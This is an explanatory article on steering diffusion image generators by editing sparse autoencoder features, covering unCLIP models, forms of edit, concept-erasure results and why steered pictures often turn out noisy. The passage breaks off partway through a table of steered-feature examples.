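# Steering Image Generators by Editing Sparse Features, and Why the Images Often Come Out Noisy

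## How unCLIP generators and sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction belongs to a feature, and some features match things a person would name, such as stripes or snow. Researchers attach SAEs to image generators to try to edit pictures by steering, which means turning one feature up or down while the generator runs and looking for the matching change in the picture. Steering sometimes works, but the pictures are often noisy, and the concept may appear only in part or not at all.

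### From random noise to a picture

The generators in question are diffusion models, and their training begins with spoiling pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed each training image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random numbers from a bell curve, one for every value in the image) in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

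The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and falls almost to 0 by the last step (step 1,000 in their experiments), when almost none of the image remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from the mixture and the step number. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from an array of pure random numbers and applies the same network again and again:

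$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate for $x_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the per-step coefficients $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the estimated noise, and every step except the last then adds a small amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. Large shapes form before fine texture. During training, the network only receives real images mixed with noise in known proportions.

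The denoising network is usually a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. A U-Net, which Ho and colleagues used, shrinks its input through a series of layers to a coarse grid, then expands it back to full size. A diffusion transformer, which *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced, cuts the input into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model does with words. Transformers have displaced U-Nets in the most advanced generators, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), but the open unCLIP generators described below use U-Nets.

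Most current models also avoid working on pixels. In the approach of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), an autoencoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. Diffusion happens there, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the typical sizes: a 256 × 256 picture becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. (This autoencoder is an ordinary part of the generator and has nothing to do with the sparse kind.)

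### What the prompt adds, and how guidance amplifies it

A text prompt is one more input to the denoising network. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the U-Net mix information from those vectors into each region of the picture. The prompt shifts the noise estimate a little at every step rather than specifying pixels, and together these shifts change the final picture.

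Generators usually exaggerate these shifts. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they discarded the condition (a class label in their case) at random and put a null token in its place, so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with the condition $c$ and without it. During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

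$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Rearranged, this is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$. The bracketed difference is the condition's contribution, and $w$ sets how much extra of it to add. Software and textbooks tend to use a scale with a different zero point. *Generative Models* (2026) in effect uses $1 + w$ as the guidance scale. A scale of 0 gives the unconditional estimate, 1 gives the ordinary conditional estimate, and values above 1 move the result further from the unconditional estimate.

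Ho and Salimans found that guidance makes samples look better but less varied. At high settings, quality can suffer too. Guidance amplifies the effect of any input, not just text, that the network has also learned to generate images without. In an unCLIP generator, that input is a vector describing an image.

### A shared space for images and text

That vector comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

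The training task is to match images with their captions. A batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions has $N^2$ possible image-caption pairs, of which only $N$ are correct. According to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ correct pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, so after training, the vectors for a photograph of a corgi and the words "a photo of a corgi" should point in similar directions.

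The image encoder outputs the image embedding. Because the encoder is trained to match whole images to captions, the embedding tends to keep details that help tell one caption's picture from another's and omit most details that captions don't mention. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes CLIP's weakness on fine visual differences to this whole-image matching.

### Running CLIP backwards

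CLIP turns pictures into embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a diffusion model to go from the embedding back to a picture, and named the approach unCLIP. It is the method behind OpenAI's DALL·E 2. The recipe is ordinary diffusion training with one added input. The researchers computed each training image's embedding $E(x)$ with a frozen CLIP, added noise to the image, and trained the network to estimate the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the embedding. Li and colleagues write the loss as

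$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_G(x_t, t, E(x))\|^2$$

This decoder adds one projection of the embedding to the code for the step number and uses another as four extra tokens alongside those of an optional caption. To make guidance possible, Ramesh and colleagues set the embedding to zero (or to a learned stand-in) in 10% of training cases and dropped the caption in 50% of training cases. Two more diffusion models enlarge the decoder's output from 64 × 64 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024.

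To generate images from text, unCLIP needs another model, the prior, which produces a plausible image embedding from a caption. Without the prior, unCLIP is an image-to-image generator. CLIP's image encoder turns a photograph into an embedding, and the decoder turns that embedding into a new picture with much the same content and style. Ordinary image-to-image tools start denoising from a compressed copy of the source picture. Hugging Face's *Stable unCLIP* documentation states that the unCLIP version of Stable Diffusion does not, and the source reaches the U-Net only as its CLIP embedding. Everything the decoder receives about the source is therefore in one vector, which makes that vector a tempting place to edit.

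The same bottleneck explains why one embedding can produce many pictures. A 1,024 × 1,024 colour image holds about three million numbers. Ramesh and colleagues' system used embeddings of 1,024 numbers, which they could compress to 319 with less than 1% error, so real images fill much less of the embedding space than its size suggests. Many pictures share almost the same embedding, and the random start of the diffusion process determines the details that the embedding doesn't specify.

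Ramesh and colleagues used this to find out what information CLIP keeps. They decoded the same embedding repeatedly with different random numbers, inferring that the embedding had kept only what stayed the same across the images. Images decoded from the embedding of a surrealist painting kept its clock and surrealist style, but shapes and orientations varied. The embedding also did not reliably record which property belongs to which object, so reconstructions of scenes with two coloured objects often swapped the colours. Legible writing came out garbled.

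Yet the embedding can hold more information than CLIP's classification shows. CLIP classified a picture of an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod with 99.98% probability. Given the same embedding, the decoder still drew apples with high probability and never drew an iPod.

The 2022 paper also describes an early form of embedding editing that doesn't use an SAE. To turn a winter landscape into an autumn one, Ramesh and colleagues took the difference between the text embeddings of two captions and rotated the image embedding towards it, typically by at most a quarter to a half of the way. The pictures changed as intended, so the decoder can produce sensible images from embeddings that didn't come from a photograph, at least for moderate moves in a well-chosen direction.

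OpenAI released neither code nor weights for its unCLIP models, as Li and colleagues point out, so outside researchers use open successors. Stability AI adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1 to accept an image embedding alongside the text prompt, in two variants, each for a different CLIP encoder. The text prompt still affects the output in both, so anyone who wants to use the embedding alone has to neutralise the prompt, as Li and colleagues did with an empty string.

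The other successor is Kandinsky 2.2. *Kandinsky* (2023) describes the model family, which combines an image prior with latent diffusion. The 2.2 decoder takes no prompt. According to Hugging Face's *Kandinsky 2.2* documentation, it is conditioned only on an image embedding and a "negative" image embedding, which serves as the baseline for guidance. The default guidance scale is 4 in Kandinsky 2.2 and 10 in Stable unCLIP. At these scales, guidance amplifies the effect of a change in the embedding at every step.

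### Splitting an activation into features

Changing a single entry of an activation vector $v$ inside such a system will rarely add snow to a picture, because individual entries tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so each concept gets a direction spread over many entries, and these directions overlap.

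An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form:

$$z = \sigma(E(v - b)), \qquad \hat v = Dz + b$$

(This $E$ is a matrix, unrelated to the CLIP encoder $E(x)$ above.) The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$, multiplies by $E$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves most entries at zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code, with one number per feature. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix $D$ and adds the offset back. Written out as a sum,

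$$\hat v = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $D$, is the decoder direction of feature $j$. If the feature has the value 3, the reconstruction contains three times its direction. What the SAE fails to reproduce, $v - \hat v$, is the reconstruction residual.

Training minimises

$$\|v - \hat v\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises the total size of the code, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two. Many recent SAEs drop the size penalty and directly limit the number of active features. With top-k sparsity, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest. Batch top-k keeps an average of $k$ entries per input across a batch, so a crowded picture can use more features than a plain one.

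The number of features is called the dictionary size, and it is usually much larger than the length of $v$. Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE for CLIP's image encoder had 65,536 features, 64 times the length of the activation. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs on activations inside the denoising U-Net of SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four steps. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, four times the activation's length, with 160 active at once. They trained each one on 384 million vectors. A single image supplies 256 of these, one for each position in a 16 × 16 grid.

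In large dictionaries, some features stop activating on any input. Because these "dead features" have no effect on the reconstruction, ordinary training can't revive them. Surkov and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to address this.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|v-\hat v\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|v-\bar v\|^2}$$

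with $\bar v$ the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. In Surkov and colleagues' tests the score rose with $k$, and mostly with dictionary size too. But raising $k$ gives up some of the sparsity that was the point of the exercise.

Sparse features are expected to match concepts because any one picture contains very few of the things that could appear in a picture. A beach photograph needs directions for sand, sea and perhaps a dog, but not for violins or escalators. If the SAE can use only a few directions for each image, the directions that work best are those for things that recur from image to image, which are often things people have words for.

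This is a reason to expect features to match concepts, but it is far from a guarantee. The loss includes no concept names and no term for the image generated after someone changes $z_j$ by hand, so an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well and still have features that work poorly for steering.

### Three meanings of "noise"

Diffusion noise is the random array that every image starts from, plus the fresh noise that many samplers add during generation. This noise is normal, and the denoising network's only function is to remove it.

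The unCLIP version of Stable Diffusion can add noise to the image embedding. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-unclip Model Card*, its `noise_level` setting runs from 0 (no noise) to 1,000 (full noise). Hugging Face's software normalises the embedding, adds the chosen amount of noise, undoes the normalisation and appends a code for the noise level, so the decoder also receives a measure of how reliable the embedding is. A higher setting makes the pictures more varied but isn't meant to make them grainy. The default is 0, and the documented Kandinsky 2.2 decoder has no such setting.

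A noisy output image still has grain, garbled texture or incoherent patches after the last denoising step. From here on, "noisy" describes the output unless otherwise stated. The random starting point alone cannot explain these flaws, because clean images start from the same kind of randomness.

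## Where a feature can be edited and how the edit is written

Researchers can attach an SAE to any layer that outputs activation vectors. In image generators they have mostly chosen the text encoder, the image embedding or the denoising network, and this choice determines how much of the picture an edit can change. How much of the original activation remains depends on the form of the edit, so two researchers who turn up the same feature by the same amount can give the generator quite different vectors.

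### Three places for an SAE

A text encoder outputs one vector per token (a word or part of a word). A researcher can change all the vectors, which alters the prompt as a whole, or only the vector for "woman" in a prompt about a woman and a child. The denoising network receives the altered vectors at every step and doesn't need to be changed. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) edits the text encoder partly because the U-Net is complicated and typically runs dozens of times per picture, so even a minor change to it can have unexpected effects. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) edits the text encoder because many generators share a handful of text encoders, so one trained SAE can serve several generators.

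An unCLIP generator's image embedding has no separate entries for regions or objects, such as the top left corner or a dog, so an edit applies to the whole picture. Someone who adds snow can't limit it to the roof, for example. An SAE can also be placed at a layer inside CLIP's image encoder, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, and the remaining layers then process the edited activations.

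Inside the denoising network, every activation belongs to a position in the picture, a block of layers and a denoising step. An edit can therefore target only the positions that cover a face, in one block, during some of the steps. This control doesn't guarantee clean results. In tests of removing horses from pictures, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) found severe artifacts at strong negative settings and incomplete removal at weaker ones.

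### Four forms of edit

The simplest edit raises feature $j$ by an amount $\Delta$, leaves the rest of the code alone, and passes the decoder's output to the generator. With $z'$ for the edited code, this plain decoding gives

$$v' = Dz' + b = \hat v + \Delta\, d_j$$

The generator receives the reconstruction $\hat v$ plus the change $\Delta$ instead of the original activation $v$, so anything the SAE failed to reproduce is missing even when $\Delta$ is zero.

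A researcher can restore the missing part by adding the reconstruction residual, $v - \hat v$, after decoding:

$$v' = Dz' + b + (v - \hat v)$$

Substituting $\hat v = Dz + b$ makes most of this cancel:

$$v' = Dz' + b + v - Dz - b = v + D(z' - z) = v + \Delta\, d_j$$

So adding the residual back is the same as adding a multiple of feature $j$'s decoder direction to the original activation. Gytis Daujotas edited an unCLIP generator this way in 2024. The equivalence assumes that only feature $j$ changed. If someone raises feature $j$ before the encoder's top-k step, it can push another feature out of the top $k$, and the edit then includes both changes.

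The size of $\Delta$ depends on how the researcher specifies the edit. Raising the feature by 5 gives $\Delta = 5$ for every picture. Setting the feature to 5 gives $\Delta = 5 - z_j$, which is large where the concept was absent and small where it was already strong. Setting the feature to zero subtracts its entire contribution to the SAE's reconstruction, $z_j d_j$, and setting it to a negative value subtracts more.

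The other two forms discard the source picture altogether. Unit-vector steering sets one feature to a high value $\alpha$ and every other feature to zero:

$$v' = \alpha\, d_j + b$$

White-image steering takes the code of a blank white picture, overwrites one feature with $\alpha$, and decodes:

$$v' = Dz^{\text{white}} + (\alpha - z^{\text{white}}_j)\, d_j + b$$

This is plain decoding applied to a white image. Kulkarni and colleagues used both forms on an unCLIP generator, with $\alpha = 50$. Neither form keeps anything from a photograph, so both are better suited to finding out what a feature adds to an image than to editing a photograph.

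### The same feature under all four forms

In this example, the activation is $v = (3, 4, 1)$, and the SAE has two features, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and offset $b = 0$. The SAE's code for $v$ is $(3, 4)$, its reconstruction is $(3, 4, 0)$, and the residual is $(0, 0, 1)$. We also assume that a white image has the code $(1, 2)$.

| Edit | Edited code | Vector the generator receives | Length |
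|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, 4, 1) | 5.1 |
| Plain decoding, feature 1 raised by 2 | (5, 4) | (5, 4, 0) | 6.4 |
| Same change, residual added back | (5, 4) | (5, 4, 1) | 6.5 |
| Unit-vector steering at 50 | (50, 0) | (50, 0, 0) | 50.0 |
| White-image steering at 50 | (50, 2) | (50, 2, 0) | 50.0 |

The reconstruction keeps 25 of the original's 26 units of squared length, or 96%. Plain decoding still sets the third entry to zero, and the damage depends on what the generator uses that entry for. Adding the residual back prevents this loss.

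Unit-vector steering produces a vector about ten times as long as $v$. White-image steering gives almost the same result here, because the white image contributes only a 2 next to the 50. A real code has many more active features, so the white image can contribute more than it does in this example.

### Removing a concept by describing it

Kim and Ghadiyaram add decoder directions to an untouched activation, but many directions at once. For their main test they trained an SAE with 3,072 features on the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The user describes a concept $C$ in words. For nudity, the description was a list that included "naked", "bare" and "topless". The SAE encodes the description as $z_C$, and the method adds the decoded result to the prompt's own activation $x$:

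$$x' = x + \lambda\, D z_C$$

Each feature's contribution changes by $\lambda$ times its value in the description. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the picture towards the concept, and a negative one pushes it away. The prompt never passes through the SAE, so it has no reconstruction error.

This steering vector is less sparse than the training setup suggests. The SAE could use 32 features per token during training, but Kim and Ghadiyaram switched off this top-k limit for steering. They say the limit can cut information that matters for both image quality and effective removal.

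The nudity removal test used I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 17.8% of the original model's pictures and 0.36% of the steered ones at $\lambda = -0.5$. Weaker steering removed less, with 0.87% flagged at −0.3 and 2.59% at −0.1. On four collections of adversarial prompts, which attackers design to get past safeguards, the average fell from 87.05% to 4.28% at $\lambda = -0.7$. MACE, an erasure method that retrains the generator, did better on those prompts, at 1.68%. Violence was harder to remove than nudity. With an SAE on the best layer, 43.73% of pictures from a set of adversarial prompts still contained it.

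To test image quality, Kim and Ghadiyaram generated pictures from ordinary captions with the nudity steering switched on. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike, rose from 16.71 to 18.67. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 31.3 to 30.8. They also asked 22 people to compare pairs of pictures based on 50 safe images. The participants preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9% of the time, and chose neither in the remaining cases.

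That is good evidence that removing nudity does little harm to pictures that had none, but the paper offers only example pictures of pushing hard towards a new concept. In one, steering away from "zoomin, magnify" made the scene look further away and also blurred it. Kim and Ghadiyaram note that high strengths sometimes changed objects they meant to keep, such as a bench whose style changed in a picture they were making more wintry.

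They also tried the method without most of the SAE's contribution. By the same algebra as above,

$$D z_C = x_C - b - r_C$$

where $x_C$ is the description's own activation and $r_C$ is its reconstruction residual. The steering vector is therefore the description's activation with the offset and the residual taken out. Kim and Ghadiyaram compared it with three simpler vectors: $x_C$ alone, $x_C$ minus the offset, and $x_C$ minus the residual. In their sample pictures, all three left some unsafe content or degraded the image. None of the three removed both the offset and the residual, so the comparison shows that the two subtractions matter together. It doesn't show that the individual features do.

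### When removing one concept weakens another

Decoder directions in a large dictionary overlap, so subtracting one feature also changes the activation's components along other features' directions. If the small example had a third feature with direction $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4, 1)$ would have a component of 5 along it. Erasing feature 1 by subtracting $(3, 0, 0)$ would reduce that component to 3.2.

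*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for these side effects before making the edit by subtracting the features for the unwanted concept, encoding the result again, and recording which other features changed most. It then removes from the steering vector any component along those features' directions. In the example, the vector to subtract becomes $(1.92, -1.44, 0)$ and the edited activation is $(1.08, 5.44, 1)$. The component along $d_3$ is back to 5, but about a third of the first entry remains. Removing the rest takes a greater steering strength, which pushes the second entry further from its original value.

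Shi and colleagues choose the layer to edit by measuring attention between words in the prompt. On I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Editing layer 10, the layer their method chose, reduced the count to 5, compared with 17 for layer 9 and 24 for layer 3. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell only from 31.34 to 31.33.

They also report an FID of 1.15, which measures how far the pictures shifted from the original model's. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's test the unedited model scores 16.71, so the two figures have different reference points. The low shift suggests that harmless prompts still produce nearly the same pictures.

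### When the decoded prompt replaces the original

Tian and colleagues use plain decoding and had to work around its drawback. Their SAE has 524,288 features and is applied to a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To erase a celebrity, they find the features that are most active for the name and drop any that are also active for a list of concepts they want to keep. They then scale down the remaining features, or make them negative, and decode.

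Reconstruction error could still affect images without a target concept, so Tian and colleagues added a gate. It estimates whether a prompt contains a target concept from the size of the error between the prompt's activation and its decoded version. If it doesn't, the original activation passes through unchanged.

With 50 celebrities erased, a face-recognition program identified none of them in the new pictures. Pictures of 100 other celebrities had a measured distance of zero from the original model's. On 10,000 real user prompts that were not in the SAE's training data, the FID relative to the original model was 0.91, against 4.18 for the next best method. Harmless prompts mostly bypass the SAE, so these results are stronger evidence about the gate than about plain decoding. For prompts that do go through the edit, the tests measure whether the concept disappeared, but not the quality of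 the picture that replaced it.

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) apply plain decoding to a single word. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the final output of T5, a text encoder in several recent generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. About 300 features are active for each token.

To find a direction for "laughing", they compare the codes of two prompts that differ only in that attribute, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". Each prompt has several tokens, so they take every feature's highest value across the prompt. They keep the features whose values rose by the largest ratio, at the level those features have in the second prompt, and set the rest to zero. One pair gave weak edits. The final method uses 100 pairs written by a language model and extracts the main direction they have in common, $d_{\text{edit}}$. This is a direction in the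 SAE's code, not a decoder direction. For the word to edit, with activation $e$, the new activation is

$$e' = S_{\text{dec}}\big(S_{\text{enc}}(e) + \omega\, d_{\text{edit}}\big)$$

where $S_{\text{enc}}$ and $S_{\text{dec}}$ are the SAE's encoder and decoder and $\omega$ is the steering strength. Kamenetsky and colleagues write that $\omega = 0$ recovers the original embedding. By this equation it recovers the reconstruction, which is the same thing only if the SAE is perfect.

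The strength of a text-encoder edit can also change during generation. Kamenetsky and colleagues start with a tiny edit and strengthen it exponentially up to a cap, because early steps set the layout and later ones fill in detail. In their example of making a woman look angry, applying the 100-pair direction at constant strength slightly altered her hair colour, necklace and dress, while the gradual schedule preserved them.

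Their main test used 63 pictures of people and 432 combinations of picture and edit, each at three or more strengths. They measured how much of the source picture was preserved and how well the result matched the requested change, and their method balanced the two better than competing methods. In a separate study with 390 pairwise comparisons, people preferred its results overall in 70% of comparisons with Flux Kontext, a dedicated editing model, and 93% with FluxSpace, another steering method.

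The "Overall" score mixes image quality with how well the edit worked, and Kamenetsky and colleagues report no separate quality score. The failures they show are unwanted changes to other attributes, not noise. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look unnatural and cartoonish. Their explanation is that the generator itself ties these attributes together, so the SAE can't fully separate them.

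### Checking that the concept arrived

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started from features instead of requested concepts. They trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and kept the roughly 10% of features that respond to nouns, adjectives and adverbs. To steer an image, they pushed the prompt's vectors along a feature's direction. They also pushed the vectors of the negative prompt, which guidance steers away from, in the opposite direction, so that guidance amplified the edit.

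They label each feature by its effect. A vision-language model compares four pictures made with and without steering and lists keywords for the differences. The most distinctive keyword becomes the label, such as "elderly", "neon" or "desert". If a feature responds to one thing in the prompt but produces another in the image, its label describes what it produces.

For 100 combinations of prompt and attribute, they then used CLIP to compare pictures with text:

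| Picture | Text | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus the attribute | 0.228 |

Olson and colleagues emphasise the statistically significant rise from 0.216 to 0.228, which suggests that the steered pictures contain something of the attribute. But steering lowered the match with the original prompt by 0.048, four times the rise from adding the attribute to the text. Some loss is expected when a picture changes, but steering would also produce this gap if it damaged or replaced other content. The table lacks a comparison of the original picture with the extended prompt, which would show how much similarity the extra word adds without steering. Olson and colleagues didn't measure image quality.

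They found Stable Diffusion 3.5 "substantially harder to steer" and attributed this to its three separate text encoders. Many of the features their SAE learned for that model had no clear meaning.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) had more success with the same family of models, on a much narrower task. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, they edited only the T5 prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. They chose the concepts in advance, including hair colours, poses and objects such as a gun or a coffee cup, and gave each one a block of ten numbers in the code. The method has no encoder, and training on about 1,500 prompts adjusts the blocks and the decoder together until they reproduce the embeddings. To swap brown hair for blond, the method zeroes the brown-hair block, fills in the blond-hair block, and decodes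 a complete new prompt embedding.

El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 edited pictures and found that the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them, including for combinations of attributes missing from the training prompts. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case. The edits also sometimes changed parts of the picture unrelated to hair.

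## What happens when features of an unCLIP generator are edited

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, steered an unCLIP generator and reported coherent pictures even after stacking many edits. Eighteen months later, Kulkarni and colleagues reported that steering a different unCLIP generator with the features of an ordinary SAE often produced noisy pictures. The two experiments also used different SAEs and forms of edit, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the noise.

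### Editing the embeddings of real pictures

Daujotas computed embeddings for 1.4 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a large open version of CLIP called ViT-bigG/14. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers. The SAE had 128 times as many features (163,840), so there were fewer than nine training pictures per feature. About 58,000 features (35%) were alive. The rest were dead, and Daujotas suspected that the SAE needed more training data.

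The live features included ones for dog breeds, times of day, emotions, political activity and quantities, such as two of something. Many of the most active features were less interesting and responded to image borders, compression artifacts or tiny differences in light and shadow.

The SAE explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings. Daujotas didn't report how many features were active in a typical picture, and a commenter on the post said explained variance is hard to interpret without that number.

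Reconstruction alone often reduced the pictures' aesthetic quality. Daujotas therefore added the reconstruction residual back whenever he edited an embedding, so Kandinsky 2.2 received the original embedding plus the change. A typical picture has many active features for similar concepts, but setting just one feature much higher was enough to change the picture without a noticeable loss of quality.

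He then built an online playground where people could edit pictures this way. They could move the subject of one photo into another, change the time of day or the number of subjects, and add concepts that the photo didn't contain. Even fairly untrained users learned to make these edits. In a reply to a comment, Daujotas added that banning a feature, either always or only when another feature was present, also worked well, though he had left that work out of the post.

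Daujotas judged by eye that the edited pictures were about as coherent and high in quality as the originals. The post gives no quality score, such as FID, and no count of failed edits in the playground.

### Why a hundred edits can be gentler than one

Daujotas also reported that users could stack hundreds of edits. Because he added the residual back, each edit only added a multiple of a decoder direction, and stacking caused no reconstruction error.

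How far a set of edits moves the embedding depends on their directions. If 100 edits each move it by a distance $\delta$, the total change has length $100\delta$ when they all point the same way, but only $10\delta$ when they are all perpendicular to each other, because the squares of perpendicular lengths add. So a hundred small edits to unrelated features may move the embedding no further than one edit ten times as strong.

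Some stacks also end up close to the embedding of a real picture. If a user replaces all the feature values of photo A with those of photo B, the result is

$$v' = v_A + D(z_B - z_A) = \hat v_B + (v_A - \hat v_A)$$

The swap produces a vector equal to the reconstruction of photo B plus the residual of photo A. The swap can change hundreds of features, yet most of the vector describes a real photograph. Daujotas lists transferring a subject between photos as one use, and this is a partial version of the swap. His report of hundreds of stacked edits is therefore weaker evidence about extreme inputs than it may seem.

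One reader who tried the playground was less satisfied. This person added about 15 to 20 features, testing each at a high value before turning it down, and wrote that steering tends to "rapidly push you way out of distribution". The edits soon produced inputs unlike the generator's training data, which it handled poorly. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some edits can still degrade a picture even when the residual is added back.

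### Two hundred feature icons

To see what individual features do, Daujotas applied each one to the same template picture at 7.5 times the maximum activation in the embeddings. He called the resulting image the feature's icon. In his examples, one icon shows the subject being held, another shows it turned into an American robin, and a third shows three of something.

A person then judged that 88% of 200 randomly sampled icons clearly showed the change, with a margin of error between four and five percentage points. (The match with the 88% of explained variance is a coincidence.)

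Editing some features barely changed the template. Daujotas found that these features tended to represent things like text or fine compression artifacts. The result for text makes sense, since Ramesh and colleagues' unCLIP decoder also garbled writing when it worked from the embedding of a real picture, and turning up a text feature won't help a decoder that can't draw legible words. A slight change in compression may be too small to notice.

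Naming the features was harder than seeing their effects. Daujotas had Google's Gemini model label each feature using its icon and some of the pictures that activated it most. The human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great. Since 88% of icons showed a clear effect, a fair number of features must visibly change the picture but have poor labels.

The icon test measured only whether the concept appeared, but a person is unlikely to see a concept clearly in a picture that is mostly noise. The result is therefore decent evidence that Kandinsky 2.2 can usually draw a coherent picture from a real embedding with one feature far above its normal range.

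### Starting from nothing or from a white image

Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to score every feature of an SAE automatically, so they used edits that don't depend on a particular photograph. Their generator combined a CLIP encoder called ViT-L with an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Replicate's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-unclip Model* page describes the variant made for this encoder. Kulkarni and colleagues don't give the text prompt, guidance scale or embedding noise level they used, each of which can affect the picture.

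They too trained their SAE on ImageNet, using a recipe from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). The recipe uses batch top-k sparsity and a Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of features. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and each larger one adds detail. They trained for 110,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096, or about 450 million activation vectors including repeats.

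The dictionary size implies activations of 1,024 numbers, which is the width of ViT-L's internal layers. Its final image embedding has 768, so the edit seems to happen inside the encoder, whereas Daujotas edited the final embedding.

For each feature, Kulkarni and colleagues made one picture by unit-vector steering and another by white-image steering, both at strength 50. Unit-vector steering has no residual to restore because it has no source picture, and they left out the residual in white-image steering.

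Kulkarni and colleagues took both the strength of 50 and the white image from Pach and colleagues, who had steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures in words. A strength that suits LLaVA may not suit an image generator, and Kulkarni and colleagues found some evidence that the two respond differently. Across 1,329 concepts, the correlation between how well a concept steered LLaVA and how well it steered the unCLIP generator was only 0.06. These were concept-supervised features, and the two systems also used different CLIP encoders and layers, so the low correlation isn't purely due to the change of generator. Still, they concluded that steerability depends largely on the task and the model. They report no unCLIP results at other strengths.

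### The picture grids

The paper and its appendix show the steered pictures in grids, with green for success, yellow for partial success and red for failure. Each picture has a concept label from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic tool that compares a feature's values across many images with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts, then picks the best match.

Kulkarni and colleagues had already sorted the features by the sum of their interpretability and steerability scores. They kept the 30,000 features with the highest totals and discarded the other 54%. The grids include both kept and discarded features from the plain SAE, alongside features they trained with concept supervision.

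| Form of edit | Discarded features | Retained features |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-vector steering | made of pores, fish bowl, slot for mail, short tufted tail | Kalahari desert, leather/fabric, round metal dial, speedometer |
| White-image steering | snake-like, hard drive, vehicle, long loose robe | small display, medium sized dog, seed drill, fish |

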